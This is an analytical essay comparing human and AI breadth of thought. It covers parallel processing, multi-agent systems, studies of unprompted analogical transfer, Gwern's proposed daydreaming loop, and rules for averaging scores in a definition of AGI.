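The brain does much of its work in parallel. The retina sends out about a million signals, each the result of a local computation, and the primary visual cortex processes them in about 10,000 modules, each covering a small patch of the scene. The brain also controls the muscles that keep the clerk upright while she talks. Spreading activation makes many of her memories slightly easier to recall at once. Global workspace theory predicts that many processes run in parallel while only a small amount of information is shared among them at any one time.

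Unfinished goals also seem to stay active in some form. *Consider It Done!* (Masicampo and Baumeister, 2011) found that people with unfulfilled goals had more intrusive thoughts while reading and did worse on unrelated tasks. Making a specific plan for the goal removed these effects, even though the goal was still unfulfilled. This suggests that something keeps track of the goal until the person has settled when to deal with it. This tracking doesn't require a second train of reasoning, because the goal could simply stay easy to trigger. The doctor's errand might have come to mind this way, triggered by the word "medicines" on the chart.

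People often think about something other than what they are doing. *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010) used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments whether they were doing so, and they were in 46.9% of the samples. Kane and colleagues (2007) asked students the same kind of question during their daily lives and found a rate of about 30%, so the frequency depends on who is asked and how.

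Neither figure measures the share of time that people spend thinking two things at once. Someone who plans dinner while washing up has only one train of thought, because their hands can do the washing up without it. Someone whose mind wanders while reading has usually stopped following the text. Mind-wandering is good evidence that people's thoughts turn readily to other parts of their lives, but people mostly have these thoughts one at a time.

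### Many copies and a vote

An ordinary language model writes one token after another, so a single conversation has one written line of thought. But a developer can run the same weights many times at once. In the simplest method, the developer gives the same question to many independent runs, with some randomness in each, and takes the most common answer.

Voting helps when runs give the right answer more often than any single wrong answer. For a question with two possible answers, if each run is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 15 runs is right 79% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time, which is worse than a single run. Real runs share weights and therefore make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from voting.

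Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used 40 runs to raise a large Google model's score on school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, gave more weight to runs in which the model was more confident. With 512 runs per question, they reached 99.9% on the problems of a hard school competition. Stopping weak attempts early saved up to 84.7% of the tokens needed to finish them all, but still used far more than a single attempt. The runs don't affect one another, so one may find the crucial step in its first paragraph while the other 511 continue without it.

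### Branches within one answer

A model can also divide a single answer into branches. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) trains a model to mark parts of its reasoning that it can work out side by side, then join the results and continue. The trained model was 1.14 to 1.53 times as fast as a similar model that reasons in sequence, with almost the same accuracy. It scored 79.9% against 78.3% on one mathematics competition and averaged 71.9% against 72.2% across six tests. The branches are not fully concurrent, because the format doesn't let one branch refer to another until they join.

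*Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) describes a way to run parallel branches without giving each its own memory. Entries from the main thread and its forks alternate in one key-value cache until the main thread writes a synchronisation marker. The cache then returns to an ordinary continuous layout. This arrangement mainly makes the writing more efficient.

Sharing a cache can also let branches influence each other while they run. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of a model that could all attend to one another's unfinished text. One copy could detect that another was already checking a case and switch to a different one. Existing reasoning models could do this without further training, though they didn't always coordinate well. Of the methods here, this comes closest to running several deliberate lines of thought that affect one another.

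*ParVL* (2026) mixes its branches much more thoroughly. It runs four branches of a model that handles images and text. Each branch normally keeps its own keys and values, but one version averages them at every layer and stores only the average, which all four branches then use. Each branch still has its own short learned prefix. The average score over nine tests fell by only 0.2 points, although the score on one mathematics test fell by 3.0. This small average loss is surprising, and it suggests that the branches may not count as four separate lines of thought. They all work on the same answer, and if averaging their keys and values does so little harm, they may not have been computing very different things.

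### A lead agent and its helpers

In larger systems, a lead agent divides a job among subagents, each with its own context window. The subagents work at the same time and send back written reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that one such team did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research questions. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding obscure facts, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work, which running subagents at the same time made easier. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent waited for each group to finish.

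The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a later project in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem and shared their findings on a common forum as they went. Over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long. The result is still impressive, but we would need to compare the team with one agent working for the same 800 hours to learn what the forum or the parallel work contributed.

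The largest published count is also Anthropic's. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 45 an hour for each agent. Calling this one system with 30,000 lines of thought would be generous, because agents like these communicate mainly through text such as messages, code and shared files, and most of them probably had no reason to read what most of the others wrote.

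OpenAI reports that its researchers often run coding agents in concurrent sessions. Although the sessions may run at the same time, a person directing several agents presumably still decides what to do about them one at a time.

### Several options in one hidden state

The last method is meant to hold several possibilities in a single line of thought. When a model writes out its reasoning, it has to choose one token at each step. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao and colleagues (2024) skipped this choice by feeding the vector from the model's final layer directly back in as the next input. They argued that a vector could keep several next steps open by blending them, much as a search explores several paths before choosing one.

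They tested this on GPT-2, a small, old model. On a logic task that requires a search through linked statements, hidden reasoning scored 97.0% and written reasoning 77.5%, and the hidden version took about 14 steps instead of 49. On school mathematics, hidden reasoning did worse, scoring 34.1% against 42.9%. Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can use such blended states to explore all routes through a network at once, one link further at each step.

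Whether this counts as concurrent thought depends on what the model does with the options. A blend that gives 60% to one route and 40% to another could be two searches, or one search that hasn't settled on a route. Two searches is a reasonable reading of the network task, because every route advances at each step. There is less reason to expect a model to work on two unrelated problems at once. In the J-space experiments, holding an unrelated concept interfered with Claude's multi-step sums, much as one task interferes with another in people.

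### How many lines, and how much passes between them

The number of lines means little without a second number, which is how much each can learn from the others before it finishes.

| Arrangement | Lines at once | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| A person's deliberate thoughts | One, or two simple tasks with some overlap | Some crosstalk, without any effort to communicate |
| A person's processing outside awareness | Very many | A great deal, though few results reach awareness |
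| Independent runs with a vote | As many as the developer pays for, such as 512 | Nothing before the vote, and then only final answers |
| ThreadWeaver's branches | Several | Nothing until they join |
| Copies that share a live cache | A few | Everything each copy has written so far |
| Lead agent with subagents | Several | Written instructions and reports |
| Continuous hidden reasoning | One, perhaps with several options | The options share one vector |

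Text passes much less information between language models than their hidden states can hold. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token can carry at most about 17 bits. A hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes each, has room for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many, although no model is likely to use all of it. If a subagent reads 100,000 tokens and returns a report of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters, the report holds about 4,000 bits at one bit per character. A person could read it aloud in five minutes. The report is 1% as long as the original material, and the lead agent receives nothing else unless it requests more.

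A person can follow about one difficult line of thought at a time, while a company can run thousands of AI agents at once, each able to plan, calculate and change its approach. For deliberate reasoning, this reverses the usual picture of a mind doing many things at once and a computer carrying out one instruction after another. People keep an advantage in how easily one concern can affect another. A person's unfinished business, perceptions and old memories all belong to the same brain, so one can alter another without first being put into a message. If one agent were arranging the mother's prescription while another examined the man with the rash, the tablets could affect the examination only if the first agent mentioned them somewhere and the second had a reason to look.

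## Testing for connections that nobody asked for

The doctor thought of the tablets without being asked, while she was busy with something else. To test for this, a researcher gives a person or an AI system some material in one setting, then poses a problem in another setting that the material would help solve, without mentioning the connection. Psychologists have run such tests since about 1980, and people do worse at them than one might expect.

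### The general and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Without help, about one student in ten thinks of this.

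In one experiment, students first memorised three stories, supposedly for a recall test. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads to it, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. When the researchers said that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, 11 of 12 students solved it. Without that hint, 3 of 15 did, and two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well.

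In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment and again found that the hint made a significant difference. She compares noticing an analogy to remembering an errand, since both require something in the present to bring back the right memory without anyone asking for it.

A low score could mean that people failed to notice the story or that they couldn't use it. A rough way to separate the two is:

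share noticed = (u − b) / (h − b)

*u* is the share of people who solve the problem without a hint, *h* the share who can solve it with one, and *b* the share who would solve it without the story. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives typical figures of 30%, 75% and 10%, so about 31% of the people who could have benefited from the story noticed the connection. Pedone et al. (2001) give similar figures. The table applies the formula to single experiments, with *b* set at 10% throughout.

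| What people had read, and when | Solved without a hint | Solved in the end | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general's story and two others, minutes before | 20% | 92% | 12% |
| The general's story alone, minutes before | 41% | 76% | 47% |
| Two similar stories, which they compared, just before | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Two similar stories, which they compared, half an hour before | 11% | 71% | 2% |
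| Two similar stories, which they compared, a week before | 7% | 47% | None |
| The tumour puzzle and its solution in a textbook, 3 to 7 days before a new puzzle | 81% | 86% | 93% |

The groups had between 12 and 35 people, so small differences mean little. The first row compares separate groups with and without a hint.

The middle three rows come from *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989). Gick and Holyoak had proposed in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983) that people transfer an idea more easily once they have drawn a general principle from several examples. Catrambone and Holyoak found that comparing two stories helped when the tumour puzzle came straight afterwards. After half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, the benefit had almost disappeared, though most people could still use the stories when told to.

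The last row has a different explanation. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook discussed the tumour puzzle. Days later, in a laboratory, the researchers asked them how to use a laser to repair the broken filament inside a sealed light bulb, when a beam strong enough to fuse the filament would crack the glass. Several weak beams were suggested by 81% of these students, compared with 10% of students who had used other textbooks. (The 86% in the table is the share who could solve the original tumour puzzle, since there was no hint.) The students who had read about the puzzle had probably learned its solution more thoroughly than people learn a short story. A laser is also much more like an X-ray than an army is. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature two situations share sends some activation to the stored memory, much as the doctor's cues added up in ACT-R. The army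 and the rays share a plan but few features that would remind a person thinking about one of the other.

By this standard, the doctor's errand was a fairly easy connection. Her mother's tablets and a rash caused by medicine obviously share a subject, so it is closer to the light bulb story than to the story of the general. Embedding search probably has the same bias towards shared subjects.

Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got people to transfer the solution unprompted after a week's delay and a change of setting. They had people read three stories instead of two and answer detailed questions about what the solutions had in common, and they slightly reworded the tumour puzzle in a way that drew attention to the shared structure. This was a lot of preparation for one idea, though years of experience may prepare an expert in a similar way.

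An analogy can also lead people to a bad answer. In another 1980 experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked students to solve the general's problem themselves and to use their answers as hints for the tumour. Ten of the 24 who had suggested sending small groups down one road in succession went on to suggest spreading the rays over time, compared with only 3 of the other 21. Spreading the rays over time doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still gets the same treatment as the tumour. A test that counts only useful connections would miss mistakes like this.

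### Whether a break helps

Many people say that good ideas come to them after they stop working on a problem. Psychologists call this incubation. *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled 117 studies and found a benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who took a break would outscore one who didn't about 58% of the time. The benefit was larger for divergent thinking (producing many possible answers, such as uses for a brick). It was also larger when people did more work before the break, and smaller when they did a demanding task during it. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did.

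The effect seems real, but it may occur because people forget a bad approach or come across something that helps, and not because the mind keeps working on the problem in the background. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people useful cues during other tasks without telling them the cues were relevant, and they did better on the unsolved problems. Christensen and Schunn conclude that at least some incubation effects come from chance encounters like these. Gick and Holyoak gave ten people a break that included an irrelevant story. One had already solved the tumour puzzle, and none of the other nine solved it after the break, but nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

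A stronger claim is that unconscious thought can weigh more information than deliberate thought. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2004 and 2006. In the standard experiment, people see twelve facts about each of four cars, then either think about them for a few minutes or do a word puzzle. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the people who were distracted chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who deliberated.

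In *On making the right choice* (2015), Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues repeated the test with 399 students, under the conditions that supporters said should produce the strongest effect. Students chose correctly 61.9% of the time after distraction and 58.2% after deliberation, a difference that chance could easily explain. For each person's first choice alone, the figures were 55.2% and 55.6%. Those first choices gave a Bayes factor of 7.83 in favour of no effect, so someone who began with even odds should end up about 89% confident that there is none. Earlier positive results came only from small studies. In *The unconscious thought advantage* (2012), Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had already failed to reproduce the effect, and *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant benefit in medical decisions.

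These failures do little to weaken the case for incubation, because choosing a car from a list of facts is a different task from connecting two distant memories. But they make it unwise to assume that powerful unconscious reasoning produces every idea that comes to mind unasked.

### Patel's question and Gwern's answer

If seeing many examples of the same principle helps people connect ideas, a language model should be very good at connecting them, since its training covers examples from nearly every field. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), asked why models that had memorised almost everything people have written hadn't made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much knowledge would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Tyler Cowen,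 who writes the blog, recalls joking in 2023 that models had made such connections but nobody had asked for them, though by 2025 he was less sure.

The experiments on the tumour puzzle suggest that Patel overestimates the moderately intelligent person, who usually misses an analogy to a story read half an hour earlier. But his question doesn't depend on any one person being good at spotting analogies. Gwern points out in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since late 2022. Even if useful connections were very rare, there should have been a few by then.

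Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and psychology, suggests two reasons why models hadn't produced major new ideas. First, they don't learn from experience, and he knows of no one with amnesia for new events who produced a major new idea. Second, they don't think between requests, whereas people's minds keep working when they have nothing to do. He connects this with the brain's default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when a person isn't concentrating on a task. His own evidence is mostly introspective. Puns, old worries and the occasional good idea come to him unasked, and they stop when he is concentrating hard. He says the idea for his essay came to him this way while he was writing about video games.

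In the discussion of Gwern's essay, one commenter questioned whether there was anything to explain and linked to possible counterexamples. One was an anecdote about a model that solved a step in making a chemical, though nobody could find a published solution to that step. The commenter called the limitation practical rather than fundamental.

### The daydreaming loop

Gwern proposes a background process that could supply the missing activity. It has four steps:

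1. Pick two stored memories at random.
2. Ask a model for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a hypothesis or a research question.
3. Ask a critic, which can be the same model with different instructions, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the good results, so that the loop can combine them with other memories later.

If the doctor's assistant ran this loop overnight, it might pick her errand and the case of the man who forgot to mention his medicine. The model might suggest that patients sometimes take a relative's pills and don't think of them as their own medicine. If the critic approved and the system stored this idea, a single retrieval could bring it back when a new patient came in with a rash. The experiments with overlapping pairs of pictures suggested that people do some of this joining while they learn.

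Gwern argues that the loop could work because judging an idea is easier than having one, much as laughing at a pun is easier than making one. He also thinks the loop would be hard to exhaust, because every stored result can be combined with everything else.

The same arithmetic makes the loop expensive. A store of *n* memories contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a store of 10,000 has 49,995,000 pairs. If the model and the critic together use 1,000 tokens on each pair, checking them all takes about 50 billion tokens. At $0.30 per million tokens, the price of a cheap model in early 2026, this would cost about $15,000. At the $10 per million that OpenAI charges for input to Astra, it would cost about $500,000. Adding one more memory creates 10,000 new pairs.

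Sets of three would be far more numerous, at about 167 billion. Gwern thinks the loop can mostly avoid searching them, because if any two of the three make an interesting pair, the system stores the result and can combine it with the third later. It would miss sets that are interesting only when all three members are combined, but he suspects these are too rare to matter.

He estimates the extra cost at less than 20 times that of ordinary use, though the basis for this is very weak. He calls the figure an upper bound "based on the human example" but gives no calculation. To derive it from people, he would need to know how much of the brain's activity goes into background search and how that compares with a model's computing. In the sentence that gives this bound, he also says a good solution might cost a hundred times as much, which is well above it.

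The bound is also small next to the number of pairs. Suppose an assistant handles 40,000 tokens a day in ordinary use, the figure used earlier for the language a person takes in and thinks. Twenty times that is 800,000 tokens, enough for 800 pairs a day. The loop would need 171 years to test every pair in the original store, even if it never repeated one, so it would have to choose promising pairs. Gwern doubts that this would save much, since the most valuable connections may be between memories that look least related.

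False connections may be a bigger problem than cost. If one pair in a million leads to something valuable, the whole store would yield 50 good ideas. A critic that accepts 90% of good ideas and only 1% of bad ones would pass 45 good ideas and about 500,000 bad ones. For even half of the accepted ideas to be good, the critic would have to accept fewer than one in a million bad ones. The loop would then reuse any false ideas it had stored, combining them with other memories. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asks whether the results might need an outside check before the system saves them. His essay includes instructions for the generator and the critic but no results from running them.

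### What systems do between requests

Since Gwern wrote, some AI products have started working when nobody is prompting them. One example is ChatGPT's "dreaming" process, but it mainly keeps memories accurate. That is useful, but very different from pairing two unrelated memories to look for a connection between them.

Sleep-time compute instead prepares a model for later questions about a text. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study a text in advance and write down inferences that might be needed. On two sets of mathematics problems, the models then needed about a fifth as much computing to answer with the same accuracy. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the text. By contrast, nothing in the patient's chart would have led anyone to expect the doctor's errand.

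A model could also connect facts during training without being asked. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Connecting the Dots*, trained models on documents that each gave the distance between an unnamed city and a known one. No single document identified the city, but a trained model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about it. The researchers found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models. Models also often fail to combine two new facts that they learned separately, a similar limit called the "two-hop curse".

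The Paris result is good evidence that training can combine scattered information. It is weaker evidence that models make connections unprompted, because every document used the same label for the unnamed city, and someone then asked which city it was. In Patel's example of two causes of one symptom, a model would have to notice a link between documents that shared no such label, and then mention it.

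### New mathematics as evidence

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which makes the claim that models produce nothing new much harder to defend. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI says that results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof guarantees only the exact statement written in Lean. Mathematicians still have to check that this is the statement they care about and that nobody had already proved it.

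Solving a problem that someone else posed doesn't fully meet Patel's challenge, since he wanted a model to notice something that nobody had asked about. The release includes a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a question that mathematicians have worked on for decades. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set draws on the hundreds of questions that Paul Erdős left open when he died in 1996. A model that solves one of these problems has been told that there is something to find and what would count as finding it.

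The researchers also posed the tumour puzzle without the hint to think of the general. If a model proves an old conjecture with a method from a distant branch of mathematics, and nobody suggested the method, it has made a connection without a hint, which most of the students failed to do. To count this as evidence of breadth, mathematicians would have to trace where the main ideas in each proof came from, because a long calculation with standard tools could be new and important without connecting distant ideas.

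The results also count against the stronger form of Gwern's explanation. Language models normally keep their weights fixed while they work, and they can reason for a long time within one request. If the model behind these manuscripts ran this way, new results in mathematics require neither continual learning nor thought between requests. The loop's main weakness is also smallest in mathematics, because Lean can easily reject a false proof. The doctor has no equivalent way to check whether a patient's rash is related to someone else's tablets. Success in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model would find useful connections in medicine or ordinary life.

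### A fair test

A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same material and test whether they use it later without a hint. For example, each could handle 60 short cases over two weeks from unrelated jobs, such as running a clinic, repairing boats and planning a festival. Ten of the cases would contain an idea that solves a later problem in a different job. Another ten would resemble a later problem on the surface but suggest a solution that doesn't work there.

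The problems would have to be new. A language model has almost certainly read about the tumour puzzle and the story of the general many times, so solving the puzzle would be weak evidence that it noticed the connection. A separate group of people and a copy of the system, neither given the 60 cases, should also try the problems to show how many can be solved without them.

Before presenting the problems, the tester would clear the system's context window, leaving it with only what its memory normally keeps. The people would have only their own memories. The tester wouldn't mention the earlier cases. Telling the people or the system to look for connections with past work would count as a hint. The system could use a daydreaming loop if its developers set it up before seeing the material and left it running for everything. After the first attempt, both the people and the system would get a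 hint and try again, which would show whether they had failed to notice an earlier case or were unable to use it.

Scoring should count false connections as well as useful ones. A system might mention all ten useful cases among 200 suggestions, while a person mentions only three cases, all of them useful. The system found more, but someone would have to check 190 useless suggestions to benefit. Judges should rate the suggestions without knowing which came from people, including good connections that the test's designers hadn't planned.

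The tester should also report how much computation the system used between the cases and the problems. Testers can't measure the equivalent in people, who may have thought about the cases in the shower or on the way home.

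## Combining the measurements into one comparison

An AI system can outdo a person at finding a fact in a million tokens and still fail to recall a relevant old case that nobody mentioned. Which has more breadth overall depends on how much weight each result gets, and no experiment can determine those weights. The best-known attempt to combine such results, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), covers mental abilities in general. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores models against that standard from 0% to 100%.

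### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many tests and working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and build their ten, each worth 10 points, from the rest.

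| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, plans, what other people know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
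| Long-term memory storage | Remembering new experiences in a later session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

If breadth means using separately acquired knowledge together, the total covers much more than breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by doing well at a favourable few. But it also notes that the definition treats breadth as coverage of many abilities and doesn't require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions.

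Only three of the ten abilities concern memory, and GPT-5 scored 8 out of 30 on those. In working memory, it got full marks for text and lost six points on sounds, images and mixtures of the two. In retrieval, it got no points for avoiding invented facts, because to score there a model has to invent answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on the SimpleQA test. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) puts GPT-5's rate above 30%, but a model with a rate of 6% would also have scored zero.

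The tests barely measure concurrency. The closest task is a version of n-back with one stream of sounds and one of images, which is worth a single point. Applying a user's preferences without a reminder is worth another point. No test checks whether a system connects two unrelated jobs.

No one seems to have published a score for a 2026 model on this scale. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, with software that lets it work as an agent, but did not score it. Epoch AI rates 2026 models on its own index, where Claude Fable 5 has 162 and the original GPT-4 has 126. Those numbers can't be converted into AGI scores or used to tell whether memory improved.

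### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

Because the total is an ordinary average, ten points for mathematics can make up for none in storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets strength in one ability hide complete failure in another. Fourati's alternative begins with a formula for a whole family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

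Each *s* is a score between 0 and 1, and *p* sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the three means are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGIₚ over every value of *p* from −1 to 1.

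A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% and a final score of 24%. Both figures come from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, which totalled 58%. The table below recalculates them from the final version, which totals 57%, and also shows the results when the zero is replaced with 1%.

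| Rule | Zero left alone | Zero replaced by one millionth | Zero replaced by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 15% | 39% |
| Fourati's measure | 22% | 23% | 36% |

Changing the replacement value from one millionth to 1% raises the geometric mean from 15% to 39%, but no memory test is precise enough to distinguish those two levels of ability.

Fourati also imagines a later model that scores 30% for storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. On the final row, this would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to 54%. The geometric mean therefore depends almost entirely on whether the system has any long-term storage.

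Fourati argues for a strict rule on the grounds that people's abilities depend on one another. For example, weak working memory limits reasoning, and a complex machine often performs only as well as its worst part. But GPT-5 scored zero for storage and ten out of ten for mathematics, so its lack of storage evidently didn't limit everything. It probably would limit performance in a job that lasts for months. A strict rule is suitable for judging whether a system could replace the purchasing clerk, while an average is more useful to a manager who can choose which tasks to hand over.

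Fourati also cites ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, as support. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on it, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made it, and unrelated scales can easily produce similar numbers.

The choice of abilities matters as much as the rule for combining them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score based on the same psychological theory, but leaves memory and speed to a separate evaluation. GPT-5's row would average 77% without memory and speed, and 27% with only the three memory abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one option among many and that a simple total can hide a critical failure. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

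### Whether stored notes count as memory

GPT-5 scored zero for storage partly because of the test's rules. The questions must come in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. In one task, the system meets several fictional people and has to answer questions about them after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In others, it has to recall a story or a phone number, or apply a procedure it was taught a week earlier.

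The new session is essential because a system that kept one long session open could answer many of the questions without having stored anything. At the earlier estimate of 40,000 tokens a day, a week's experience is 280,000 tokens, which would fit easily into the context window of a current model.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a system uses a strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another. They argue that a long context window can stand in for long-term storage, but it is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails when a task builds up context over days or weeks. Retrieval from outside sources, they add, covers for the model's unreliable recall of what its weights contain and its lack of a continually updated memory of its own experiences. In their view, these workarounds create "a brittle illusion of general capability",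 which can mislead people about how soon AGI will arrive. They would accept a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights, such as a LoRA add-on.

Some of the evidence on memory supports them. Models that find a planted sentence almost perfectly do much worse when they have to combine information from a whole text, and assistants often fail to act on a fact they have stored. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) also find, in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, that memory remains largely outside the model. If so, the systems of late 2026 might still score close to zero under these rules.

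Others would reply that a system should take the test with its tools, since people use notebooks, calendars and colleagues. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper, and more still with mathematical software, so any fixed human standard involves an arbitrary choice of tools and time. ChatGPT's memory is also part of the product that people use. With memory on, ChatGPT would probably pass some of the storage tests, such as remembering how a user signs off emails, but it might not recognise a voice or redraw a diagram.

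The ban on workarounds is also hard to apply consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues allowed GPT-5 to write out its reasoning before answering test questions, even though this uses a strength in writing to make up for what the model can't do in a single pass.

People normally take memory tests without notes, which is a good answer to the notebook comparison. If the human standard comes from people working unaided, giving notes only to the AI system would be unfair. A comparison could allow notes for both or for neither, but the two versions measure different things.

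Someone deciding whether to give an assistant a year-long project needs to know what the whole product can do, and where its memory is stored matters little. Predicting how the assistant will fail requires the stricter test, because a system that depends on notes will fail when nobody wrote the relevant note or the search missed it. The choice of test also affects forecasts. Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott think storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough rather than ordinary engineering. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Someone who accepts notes as memory might reasonably expect that score sooner.

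### A procedure for a fair comparison

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, criticises earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Burnell and Kelly's announcement of the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), also launched a competition to build the necessary tests. According to the summary in *Gubernaut* (2026), testers give systems and people the same private problems, then plot each system's profile against the range of human scores. A comparison of breadth could adapt this method as follows.

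1. Fix the boundary of each system. For the AI, the tester states whether it includes stored memory, search tools and several agents. For the person, the tester states whether notes, a phone or a colleague's help are allowed.
2. Match the information available. As in the test for unprompted connections, both sides work through the same newly written material, and the tester compares their results with those of people and a copy of the system that never saw it.
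3. Run the AI with its memory on and off. *Gubernaut* calls this a paired design and used it for a different add-on. A profile of the whole system shows how capable it is, while the paired runs show what one component changed. For storage, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) suggests supplying facts a few at a time over several days, then testing recall the next day and a week later to draw a forgetting curve.
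4. Vary how many items a task requires the system to combine, for example one, two, four and eight. After each task, the tester asks for every item separately. If a system can state all the items on 80 tasks but solves only 40 of them, it combines what it remembers half the time.
5. Set limits on time and cost before starting. Otherwise an AI system can try hundreds of answers while the person tries one.
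6. Choose the averaging rule before seeing any results, and publish the separate scores beside the total.

Suppose a purchasing clerk and an AI assistant each spend a month on two unrelated jobs and then take the tests. The clerk may use a notebook unless the table says otherwise. All figures below are invented.

| Invented result, 40 tasks per row | Clerk | Assistant, memory off | Assistant, memory on |
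|---|---|---|---|
| Span: combines two facts on the page | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Span: combines eight facts on the page | 45% | 70% | 70% |
| Reach: uses an earlier case when asked about it | 80% | 5% | 90% |
| Reach: uses a case from the other job, unasked | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Learning: applies the firm's own rules after a month, with notes taken away | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Concurrency: handles two linked jobs at once | 35% | 85% | 85% |
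| Ordinary average | 58% | 43% | 59% |
| Geometric mean | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| False connections for each useful one | 2 | 12 | 8 |
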